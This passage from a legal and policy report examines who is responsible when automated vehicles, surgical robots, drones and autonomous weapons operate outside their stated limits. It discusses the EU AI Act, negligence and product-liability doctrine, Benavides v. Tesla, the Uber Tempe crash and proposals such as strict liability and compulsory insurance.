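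- Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice anomalies and unexpected performance, override the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

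Suppose a surgical robot uses a learned model to track tissue, and smoke from a cutting instrument makes the tracking less accurate. The provider has to discover this problem if it reasonably can, warn hospitals about it, and make the system cope with smoke as well as possible. During an operation, the surgeon has to notice the poor tracking and stop the robot. If the problem keeps happening, the hospital has to stop using the robot until somebody fixes it.

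None of these articles explicitly requires the robot to detect the smoke. An authority could argue that a system that can't detect it isn't resilient enough, but the provider could reply that the surgeon is watching. That reply is weak if the surgeon sees a clear picture of the tissue and can't tell that the software has lost track of it.

A robot that stops moving with an instrument inside a breathing patient may not be in a safe state. The provider may need to make the robot release its grip or let the surgeon withdraw the instrument by hand.

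An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has delayed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates, although the Commission had proposed linking the delay to readiness (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), a year later than lawmakers originally planned.

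The amendment also changed which robots the duties cover. The Act lists EU product laws in two sections of an annex, and its high-risk requirements apply directly only to products in Section A, such as medical devices. Only a few articles apply to products in Section B, according to the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cars and aircraft were already in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery there too, so a manufacturer shouldn't need separate assessments for the AI and the whole machine (EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*).

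The Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until then, a new driverless forklift must meet the machinery rules described above, including those on learning and supervision, but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The AI Act's articles on stated limits and human oversight will therefore apply directly to surgical robots, but to most of the other robots in this section only through separate product laws, if at all.

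The Omnibus also clarified which AI components count as safety components, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that serves only convenience or performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A learned monitor that limits a surgical robot's force would count because its purpose is to reduce danger. Route-planning software in a hospital delivery robot would also count if an error could send the robot down a flight of stairs, even though the software might look like a convenience.

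### Weapons that leave their time or area

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, as well as weapons with less autonomy. Testing and other measures must ensure that a weapon completes an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

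A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search a square 5 kilometres on each side for enemy radars for 30 minutes. The munition can check both limits with a clock and a position sensor. But if jamming blocks satellite positioning and the munition's speed estimate is wrong by 2 m/s, after ten minutes it could be 1.2 kilometres from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside the area, it would have to keep 1.2 kilometres from every edge. That leaves a square 2.6 kilometres across, or 27% of the original area.

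The munition may be unable to ask the operator for input while the enemy is jamming the radio, so it would have to end the engagement. For semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, the directive requires designers to ensure that the weapon doesn't pick new targets by itself when it loses contact. Ending an engagement isn't necessarily safe, because a munition that can't return still has to come down somewhere with its explosives.

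Limits on time and area also leave out the most important question, whom the weapon is about to hit. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Red Cross considers the duty to cancel or suspend binding on every country as customary law.

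With an autonomous weapon, a change may not "become apparent" to anyone. If a bus full of refugees stops beside the radar 20 minutes after launch, the commander may be unable to see it and the munition may be unable to recognise refugees. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, even if one could argue that the duty to cancel never arises because nobody knew of the change. They know before launch that nobody will be watching, so they could choose a weapon with a video link, shorten the search to five minutes or keep it away from roads. Relying on what they knew at launch becomes harder to justify as the search gets longer and covers a wider area.

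### Why some rules rely on the machine and others on a person

The time available explains part of the difference, as it does on the road. A ship's officer may have hours to respond to a storm, while a drone about to cross its boundary has seconds. But time doesn't explain why Part 107 requires a pilot to judge wind that the drone could measure sooner and better.

The history of each industry seems to explain more. Flying and shipping already had licensed pilots and masters when automation arrived, so regulators could add duties to those roles and punish people who neglected them. The Machinery Regulation comes from product law, which sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a product. A manufacturer can design a forklift that stops itself, but it can't promise that a warehouse worker in another country will stay alert. Similarly, Part 108 would move duties from individual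 pilots to companies because nobody would be on site watching each drone.

A machine can compare a position, a time or a roll angle with a stored number, but there is no accepted number for "excessive" civilian harm, because it depends on weighing lives against a military advantage that changes during a battle. Recognising every civilian in view would not be enough to decide whether the harm is excessive, so Article 57 leaves that judgement to people.

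Lawmakers also want somebody to answer for the result, and this can lead them to make a person responsible for detecting that a machine has exceeded its limits, even when the machine would do it better. The two duties can be separate, as they are under the ship code, which requires the systems to detect that they have left their limits and keeps the master responsible for the ship. The master can then fairly be asked why nobody acted on an alarm, or why the ship sailed with a detector that didn't work. It would be much less reasonable to ask why, from an office on shore, he failed to notice something that only the ship's sensors could have detected.

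## Who is liable when the limits were crossed and nobody noticed?

In a negligence case, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general kind. They don't expect anyone to foresee an accident in detail. So even if no designer could have predicted that this bridge would wash out on this night, courts mostly wouldn't conclude from that alone that the maker had no legal duty to detect the danger, or that the designers weren't careless when the van drove into the gap.

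### The kind of harm and its exact course

Two British rulings from the early 1960s set out the test. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Welding sparks later ignited the oil, and the fire damaged a wharf. The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that they were not liable for the fire, even though anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

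In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy played with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

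The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a lid fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer was not liable.

After the van drives into the river, the injured person's lawyer will say that it ran off the end of a road, while the maker's lawyer will say that an overnight flood carried away a bridge that every map still showed. The first description is broader and seems more natural, because roads sometimes end unexpectedly. In September 2022, Philip Paxson died in North Carolina after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that its maps had directed him there even though people had reported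 the collapse.

Floods and black ice are easier cases. Waymo's flood recall is public, so a rival can hardly claim that nobody imagined a robotaxi driving into deep water. Drivers in cold countries know about ice, so a maker that forgot to include it in the van's ODD can't cite that omission as evidence that ice was unforeseeable.

### Where an act of God is still a defence

Defendants sometimes plead an act of God, a natural event so extraordinary that no reasonable precaution would have guarded against it. The defence succeeded in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), after exceptional rain burst a landowner's ornamental lakes and the water carried away four bridges. But in 1917, the House of Lords refused to excuse a Scottish town that had altered a stream to make a paddling pool, even though the rain that flooded its neighbours was also extraordinary.

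A van company will find the defence even harder to use, because it can check the weather forecast and keep its vans in the depot. The defence might work if an earthquake brought down a bridge while the van was crossing it. If the bridge had fallen ten minutes before the van arrived, and the van's lidar had detected no road ahead, the company couldn't blame the earthquake alone.

A burst water main caused the damage under the road described earlier, so the hollow road isn't an act of God. The company would probably win anyway, for the reason the Court of Appeal gave in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. The hospital hadn't been negligent, because doctors didn't know at the time that this could happen, though a hospital that made the same mistake in 1954 would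 have been.

### How much precaution is enough?

Foreseeing a danger doesn't oblige a company to prevent it at any cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss the accident would cause. If the precaution reduces that probability without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction.

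Suppose each van has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over its working life, of causing a £1,000,000 crash in fog. A £200 visibility sensor that prevents 80% of these crashes would save an average of £800 per van, so on these figures leaving it out is negligent.

False alarms are part of the burden, B. If the sensor makes the van stop needlessly 100 times at a cost of £10 each, B rises to £1,200, and the company could reasonably reject that design. But it would also have to consider making the van slow down instead of stopping when the alarm goes off. If each false alarm then costs £1, B is just £300.

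For software, the size of the fleet matters too. A monitor that costs £2 million to develop comes to £2,000 per van for a fleet of 1,000, but £40 for a fleet of 50,000. The formula would therefore excuse the smaller company for omitting it, although a cyclist faces the same danger from either company's vans. A court might reply that the smaller company could have bought a monitor from someone else or kept its vans on safer streets.

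The formula also helps with conditions that nobody listed. Suppose a check for missing road surface costs £40 per van. If the lifetime chance of meeting a washed-out bridge is 1 in 100,000 and the crash would cost £2,000,000, the expected benefit is £20 and the check seems too expensive. But it would also detect landslides, open trenches and other gaps in the road. If all these dangers together are five times as likely as the missing bridge, the benefit is £100. A company that assesses each danger separately will undervalue any precaution that works against many of them.

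All these probabilities are guesses, and courts rarely do the arithmetic. English judges weigh much the same factors without a formula. In a second *Wagon Mound* case, decided in 1966 on different evidence, the Privy Council accepted that a fire was possible but very unlikely. It still held the defendants liable, because the ship's engineer could have prevented the spill at no cost.

### A safer design that the maker could have used

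In many American states, an injured person can sue over a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

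In the black ice case, the van's maker would probably lose under the risk-utility test. An engineer could testify that a cheap thermometer would have let the software cap the van's speed whenever the air was below 3°C. In the hollow road case, the only alternative design is £50,000 of ground-penetrating radar, which a jury would probably not find reasonable.

The claimant has to name the alternative design, and usually needs an expert to do it. This can be difficult with a learned model. An expert may be able to show that the camera software missed a cyclist in low sun, but not which change to the training would have prevented the error. It is easier to propose a change outside the model, such as a second kind of sensor or a lower speed when the sun is in the camera's view.

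### Warnings and updates

A maker can also be liable for failing to explain a product's limits. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, argue that developers may be unable to make a robot's behaviour fully predictable but have a great deal of control over how they test it and what they tell other people about it. They would therefore look for fault in four places:

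- Developers didn't tell the company assembling the robot how its sensors can misidentify things.
- Somebody translated a human goal wrongly into software.
- The tests left out a situation that they should have included.
- Nobody gave users a clear account of the robot's limits.

In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The robot presumably didn't detect the hair as an obstacle. Its designers may not have considered people sleeping on mats, which is much more common in Asia than in Europe or America. A company may therefore fail to list a condition that is part of its customers' everyday life, and a court is unlikely to call such a condition unforeseeable.

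Smart and colleagues prefer a specific warning, such as one saying that a car works properly only on paved surfaces, to a broad disclaimer that leaves the user to bear the risk. But the cyclist never sees the manual, so even a good warning protects her only if it reaches someone who can keep the van away from her.

The maker's duties can continue after the sale. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), an English court held a carmaker liable because it knew that wheels were coming off one of its models and didn't warn the owners. American courts may also require a warning after a sale, but they have been reluctant to make companies recall or rebuild products without a government order. That reluctance made sense when a repair meant bringing in every car, but a company that can send new software to its whole fleet overnight has a weaker excuse for leaving a known fault in place. Smart and colleagues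 cite Bryant Walker Smith's 2014 argument that sellers could have greater duties as they become more closely connected to their products and users.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to apply to older products. Under both, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

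The new directive expressly includes software, whether it is built into a robot or supplied separately. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as a live feed of road closures. If a defect in the feed sends the van to the missing bridge, the van's maker can be liable, provided the feed was within the maker's control.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, its instructions, any ability to keep learning, and its effect on other connected products. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. That could increase the liability risk for companies that sell runtime monitors, because the monitors are meant to detect problems.

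When nobody noticed that the van had left its ODD, the victim may have no way to prove what happened, since the maker holds the sensor data. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. The court must presume that the van was defective if any of these is true:

- The maker doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The van breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
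- The van obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The mandatory rules include the EU's requirement that a fully automated vehicle recognise the boundaries of its ODD. A van that has a declared visibility limit but cannot measure visibility might therefore count as defective unless its maker could prove otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

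Software updates extend the maker's liability. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a van goes on sale in 2027, and in 2029 its maker learns that the braking software misjudges ice. If the maker could send a correction and doesn't, it can't rely on the van's state in 2027. A better update doesn't by itself make the older version defective, though, so makers don't have to give every van every improvement.

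### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, under which a maker isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the maker still controlled it. The maker's own ignorance is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the old directive, that the test includes the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. The court's adviser in that case suggested that research published only in Chinese, in a local Manchurian journal, might not count as accessible.

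The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect in the product, regardless of what the product itself could detect. No available camera or radar can reliably measure how much grip the van will have on the road ahead. But engineers know about this weakness, so the maker can't claim that nobody could have discovered it.

The English High Court reached a similar conclusion about infected blood in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that knowing about the risk was enough to rule out the defence. By the same reasoning, a maker that knows its vans can't detect ice can't use the defence just because no sensor could have found a particular icy patch.

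The hollow road is different because the maker should win at an earlier stage. The public isn't entitled to expect a van to detect a cavity that no human driver could see and that only very expensive equipment might find, so the van would have no defect and the maker wouldn't need this defence. The defence wouldn't help anyway, because engineers also know that vans can't detect hidden cavities.

The defence might succeed if a learned model had a weakness of a type that no researcher had described and no existing test could reveal. Once someone published a paper about the weakness, the defence would begin to fail, even for vans already on the road that the maker could still update. EU countries may also keep or introduce some exceptions to the defence. No court has yet applied the new wording to a driverless vehicle, and judges may not follow the blood case.

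### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury has had to divide responsibility between a driver and the maker of a driver assistance system he was using outside its stated conditions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Tesla's Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the Tahoe.

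The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on other roads until McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. The software could apparently distinguish the roads named in the manual from others, but it used this ability to limit the car's speed and not to keep the feature within its ODD.

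The car also detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe before the crash. It didn't brake or give an audible warning. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe.

McGee had often ignored the system's prompts to pay attention. In three months of owning the car, he received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. One came during the journey that ended in the crash. He accepted that watching the road was his job, but also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

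The claimants said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The claimants' experts said General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system. Tesla replied that under industry guidance at the time, the driver decides when to use driver assistance. It also pointed out that restricting Autopilot wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating or looking for his phone.

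Judge Beth Bloom decided in June 2025 that a jury should hear the case. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a reasonable jury could find that the design encouraged McGee to rely on the car too much. The claimants also argued that the warnings in the manual, though they seemed clear enough, were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025).

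In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of total losses of about $129 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it.

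Tesla has appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and three other industry groups filed in July to support Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was made. The groups say that restricting Autopilot by location, watching drivers with a camera and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard at the time. They add that more automatic braking could have caused needless stops and rear-end crashes, and that large verdicts will discourage makers from adding safety features.

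The argument about braking has some force, since false alarms have drawbacks, but it is much weaker against a restriction by road type. Tesla had chosen that limit itself and printed it in the manual, and the car could apparently recognise at least some of the roads that fell outside it. The argument about discouraging new features may hold for the punitive damages, which are almost five times the compensation. But a maker required to enforce its own stated limits, where it can do so cheaply, would still be free to add any feature it likes.

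The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Until the appeal court rules, other courts should treat the verdict with caution. Juries don't give detailed reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the 33% of fault assigned to Tesla was for letting the driver, McGee, use Autopilot on that road and how much was for failing to keep him attentive.

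The victims were also bystanders, which affected the result. A comment from Marquette University Law School points out that in most US states, a driver with McGee's share of the blame would have recovered nothing from Tesla. Under the new EU directive, a bystander could recover the whole loss from the maker of a defective car, even if the driver's carelessness contributed to it. The maker would then have to claim the driver's share from the driver.

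### The safety driver in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. When it detected that a crash was coming, it waited a second before braking, because Uber had added this delay to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated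 driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other.

Vasquez was looking down for much of the journey. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another device. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and failure to deal with the way people lose attention when automation works well. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

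Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Criminal law helps to explain the difference. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it is easier to show that one person looked at a screen than to attribute a death to decisions spread across a company. But pedestrians often cross roads away from crossings, and a careful maker should have found that the software did not allow for this. It is odd, then, that the only person convicted was the one Uber had employed to make up for such omissions.

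### When the robot does give a warning

A surgeon who ignores a robot's warning is in a different position from a supervisor who never receives one. De Snaijer's *Trusting Robots* examines this under Swiss criminal law, and one of its examples is CARLO, a robot that cuts bone with a laser. If CARLO warns the surgeon that she can't safely make a planned cut, she must understand the warning, check whether it is right and be able to finish the operation without the robot. She may overrule the warning if she has a good reason and records it.

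A surgeon who ignores the robot's warning because she doesn't understand it or isn't paying attention acts with criminal negligence. She can also be negligent for taking on an operation with a robot she can't handle. If the robot makes a sudden mistake that no careful surgeon could have stopped, she has not breached her duty.

Whether a surgeon is liable for overruling a warning also depends on how reliable the robot's warnings are. If 99 of the last 100 were false, her decision to overrule the next one may be reasonable, and the maker should have to explain why it sold such a poor alarm. If the robot never detects the danger and the surgeon can't see it either, there is little reason to hold her responsible.

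Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) also caution in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* that courts may hold people who work with a machine to a higher standard than others doing the same job without one, if they presume that anyone who ignores a machine's warning is negligent. By installing a robot that readily gives warnings, a hospital could then expose its surgeons to more prosecutions, even while making operations safer.

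De Snaijer thinks Swiss law already places too heavy a burden on surgeons, who must use robots when good practice requires it but remain answerable for nearly everything the robots do. Members of a surgical team may trust each other to do their jobs properly unless something suggests otherwise. She would extend this principle to robots certified by a competent authority, but surgeons would have to stay suspicious of uncertified ones. This seems reasonable under the conditions the certificate covers, but a surgeon who knows that smoke or bleeding has taken the robot outside those conditions shouldn't be able to rely on the certificate.

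### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

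Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and many early accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish also discusses Air France 447, whose crew took over the aircraft with little information about what had gone wrong.

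Some operators do neglect clear duties. Vasquez's employer had told her to watch the road and had banned phone use while driving. McGee had received repeated warnings. Calling either of them a victim of automation would be unfair to the people they harmed, and might encourage other drivers to be careless.

The two views are compatible, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming the other less. McGee's carelessness didn't reduce what Tesla could have done to restrict Autopilot, and Uber's bad decisions didn't make it acceptable for Vasquez to look away. Elish's idea is most useful as a check on how investigators assign blame. Before they blame the operator, they should ask what she could see, how long she had to react, and whether her employer knew that people in her position tend to stop paying attention. Given the evidence on takeovers and vigilance, a company has good reason to expect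 that inattention.

The answers to these questions favour the driver whose van leaves its ODD on black ice. She had no warning, couldn't see the ice and may have been entitled to read. The answers are much less favourable to McGee, who knew he had to watch the road and would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away.

### Proposals for changing the rules

Under strict liability, the maker or operator would pay for harm the robot causes, whether or not anyone was careless. In 2014, David Vladeck gave four reasons for this rule, which Smart and colleagues quote. Injured people who did nothing wrong deserve compensation. Makers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Strict liability avoids the expense of long disputes about fault that may be impossible to prove. And a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one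 based on fault.

Strict liability would also affect where companies send their robots. Suppose each van earns £200 a year on streets with old water mains, and causes an average of £300 a year in harm by falling into cavities that nobody could detect. Under negligence, the company pays for none of this harm and keeps driving there. Under strict liability, it loses £100 a year per van and has a reason to choose other streets or invent a better detector.

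The drawback is that human drivers fall into the same holes without paying. If human-driven vans cause £500 of harm a year on those streets, a rule that removes only the robots makes the streets more dangerous. This is a reason to apply the same rule to both, or at least to compare them before choosing a rule.

Others would judge the machine's behaviour much as courts judge a person's. In "The Reasonable Computer" (2018), Ryan Abbott proposes that when a maker shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, a court should consider whether the machine's action was negligent, without examining its design. The maker would pay if the action was negligent. As machines improve, courts could compare them with a reasonable machine instead of a reasonable person. William Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver, and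 that the manufacturer should be liable for any breach.

If courts judged a self-driving van against a careful human driver, victims would need much less expert evidence. A careful driver stops at deep floodwater, so a van that drives in is negligent, whether the fault was in the sensor, the training data or the planning software. But a human is a poor standard where machines have better senses. If the van's radar can detect a stalled car through fog that blinds people, the maker shouldn't escape liability just because a human would have hit the car too. A good overall safety record shouldn't excuse a particular mistake either, any more than 20 years of careful driving excuse running a red light.

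Compulsory insurance would get victims their money sooner. A 2018 British law already makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault, including the maker. It can also limit or refuse cover for an owner who knew or should have known about a safety-critical update but didn't install it.

An insurer that handles hundreds of claims may notice that one model keeps crashing on cold, clear nights, a pattern no single victim could discover. It can then charge more for that model or demand the sensor data. But if it raises everyone's premium and never pursues the maker, careful companies help pay for crashes caused by careless ones.

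Statutory immunity, such as Britain's protection for the user-in-charge of a self-driving vehicle, protects users but does not compensate victims. Provided the law makes somebody else answerable, it guards against the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for the failures of a machine they had little control over. It should not cover users who disable a sensor or send out a van after a warning that conditions are outside its limits.

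The rules would give different results for the van on black ice and the van on the hollow road. The results in the table apply if the injured person did nothing wrong, and they leave out any claim against the water company for the burst main.

| Rule | Black ice | Hollow road |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Maker pays if the victim proves that it should have allowed for ice | Victim bears the loss |
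| Strict liability for makers | Maker pays | Maker pays |
| Comparison with a careful human driver | Maker pays if such a driver would have slowed down | Victim bears the loss |
| Compulsory insurance without proof of fault | Insurer pays and may claim from the maker | Insurer pays and probably can't recover the money from the maker |
| Immunity for users | User is protected; payment depends on the other rules | User is protected; payment depends on the other rules |

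Lawmakers can combine these rules. For example, an insurer could pay the victim at once, the user could keep her immunity, and the maker could reimburse the insurer whenever the van drove worse than a careful human or a comparable machine. Everyone who pays premiums for driverless vans would then share the cost of the hollow-road accident, so the worker in the hole would not have to bear it.
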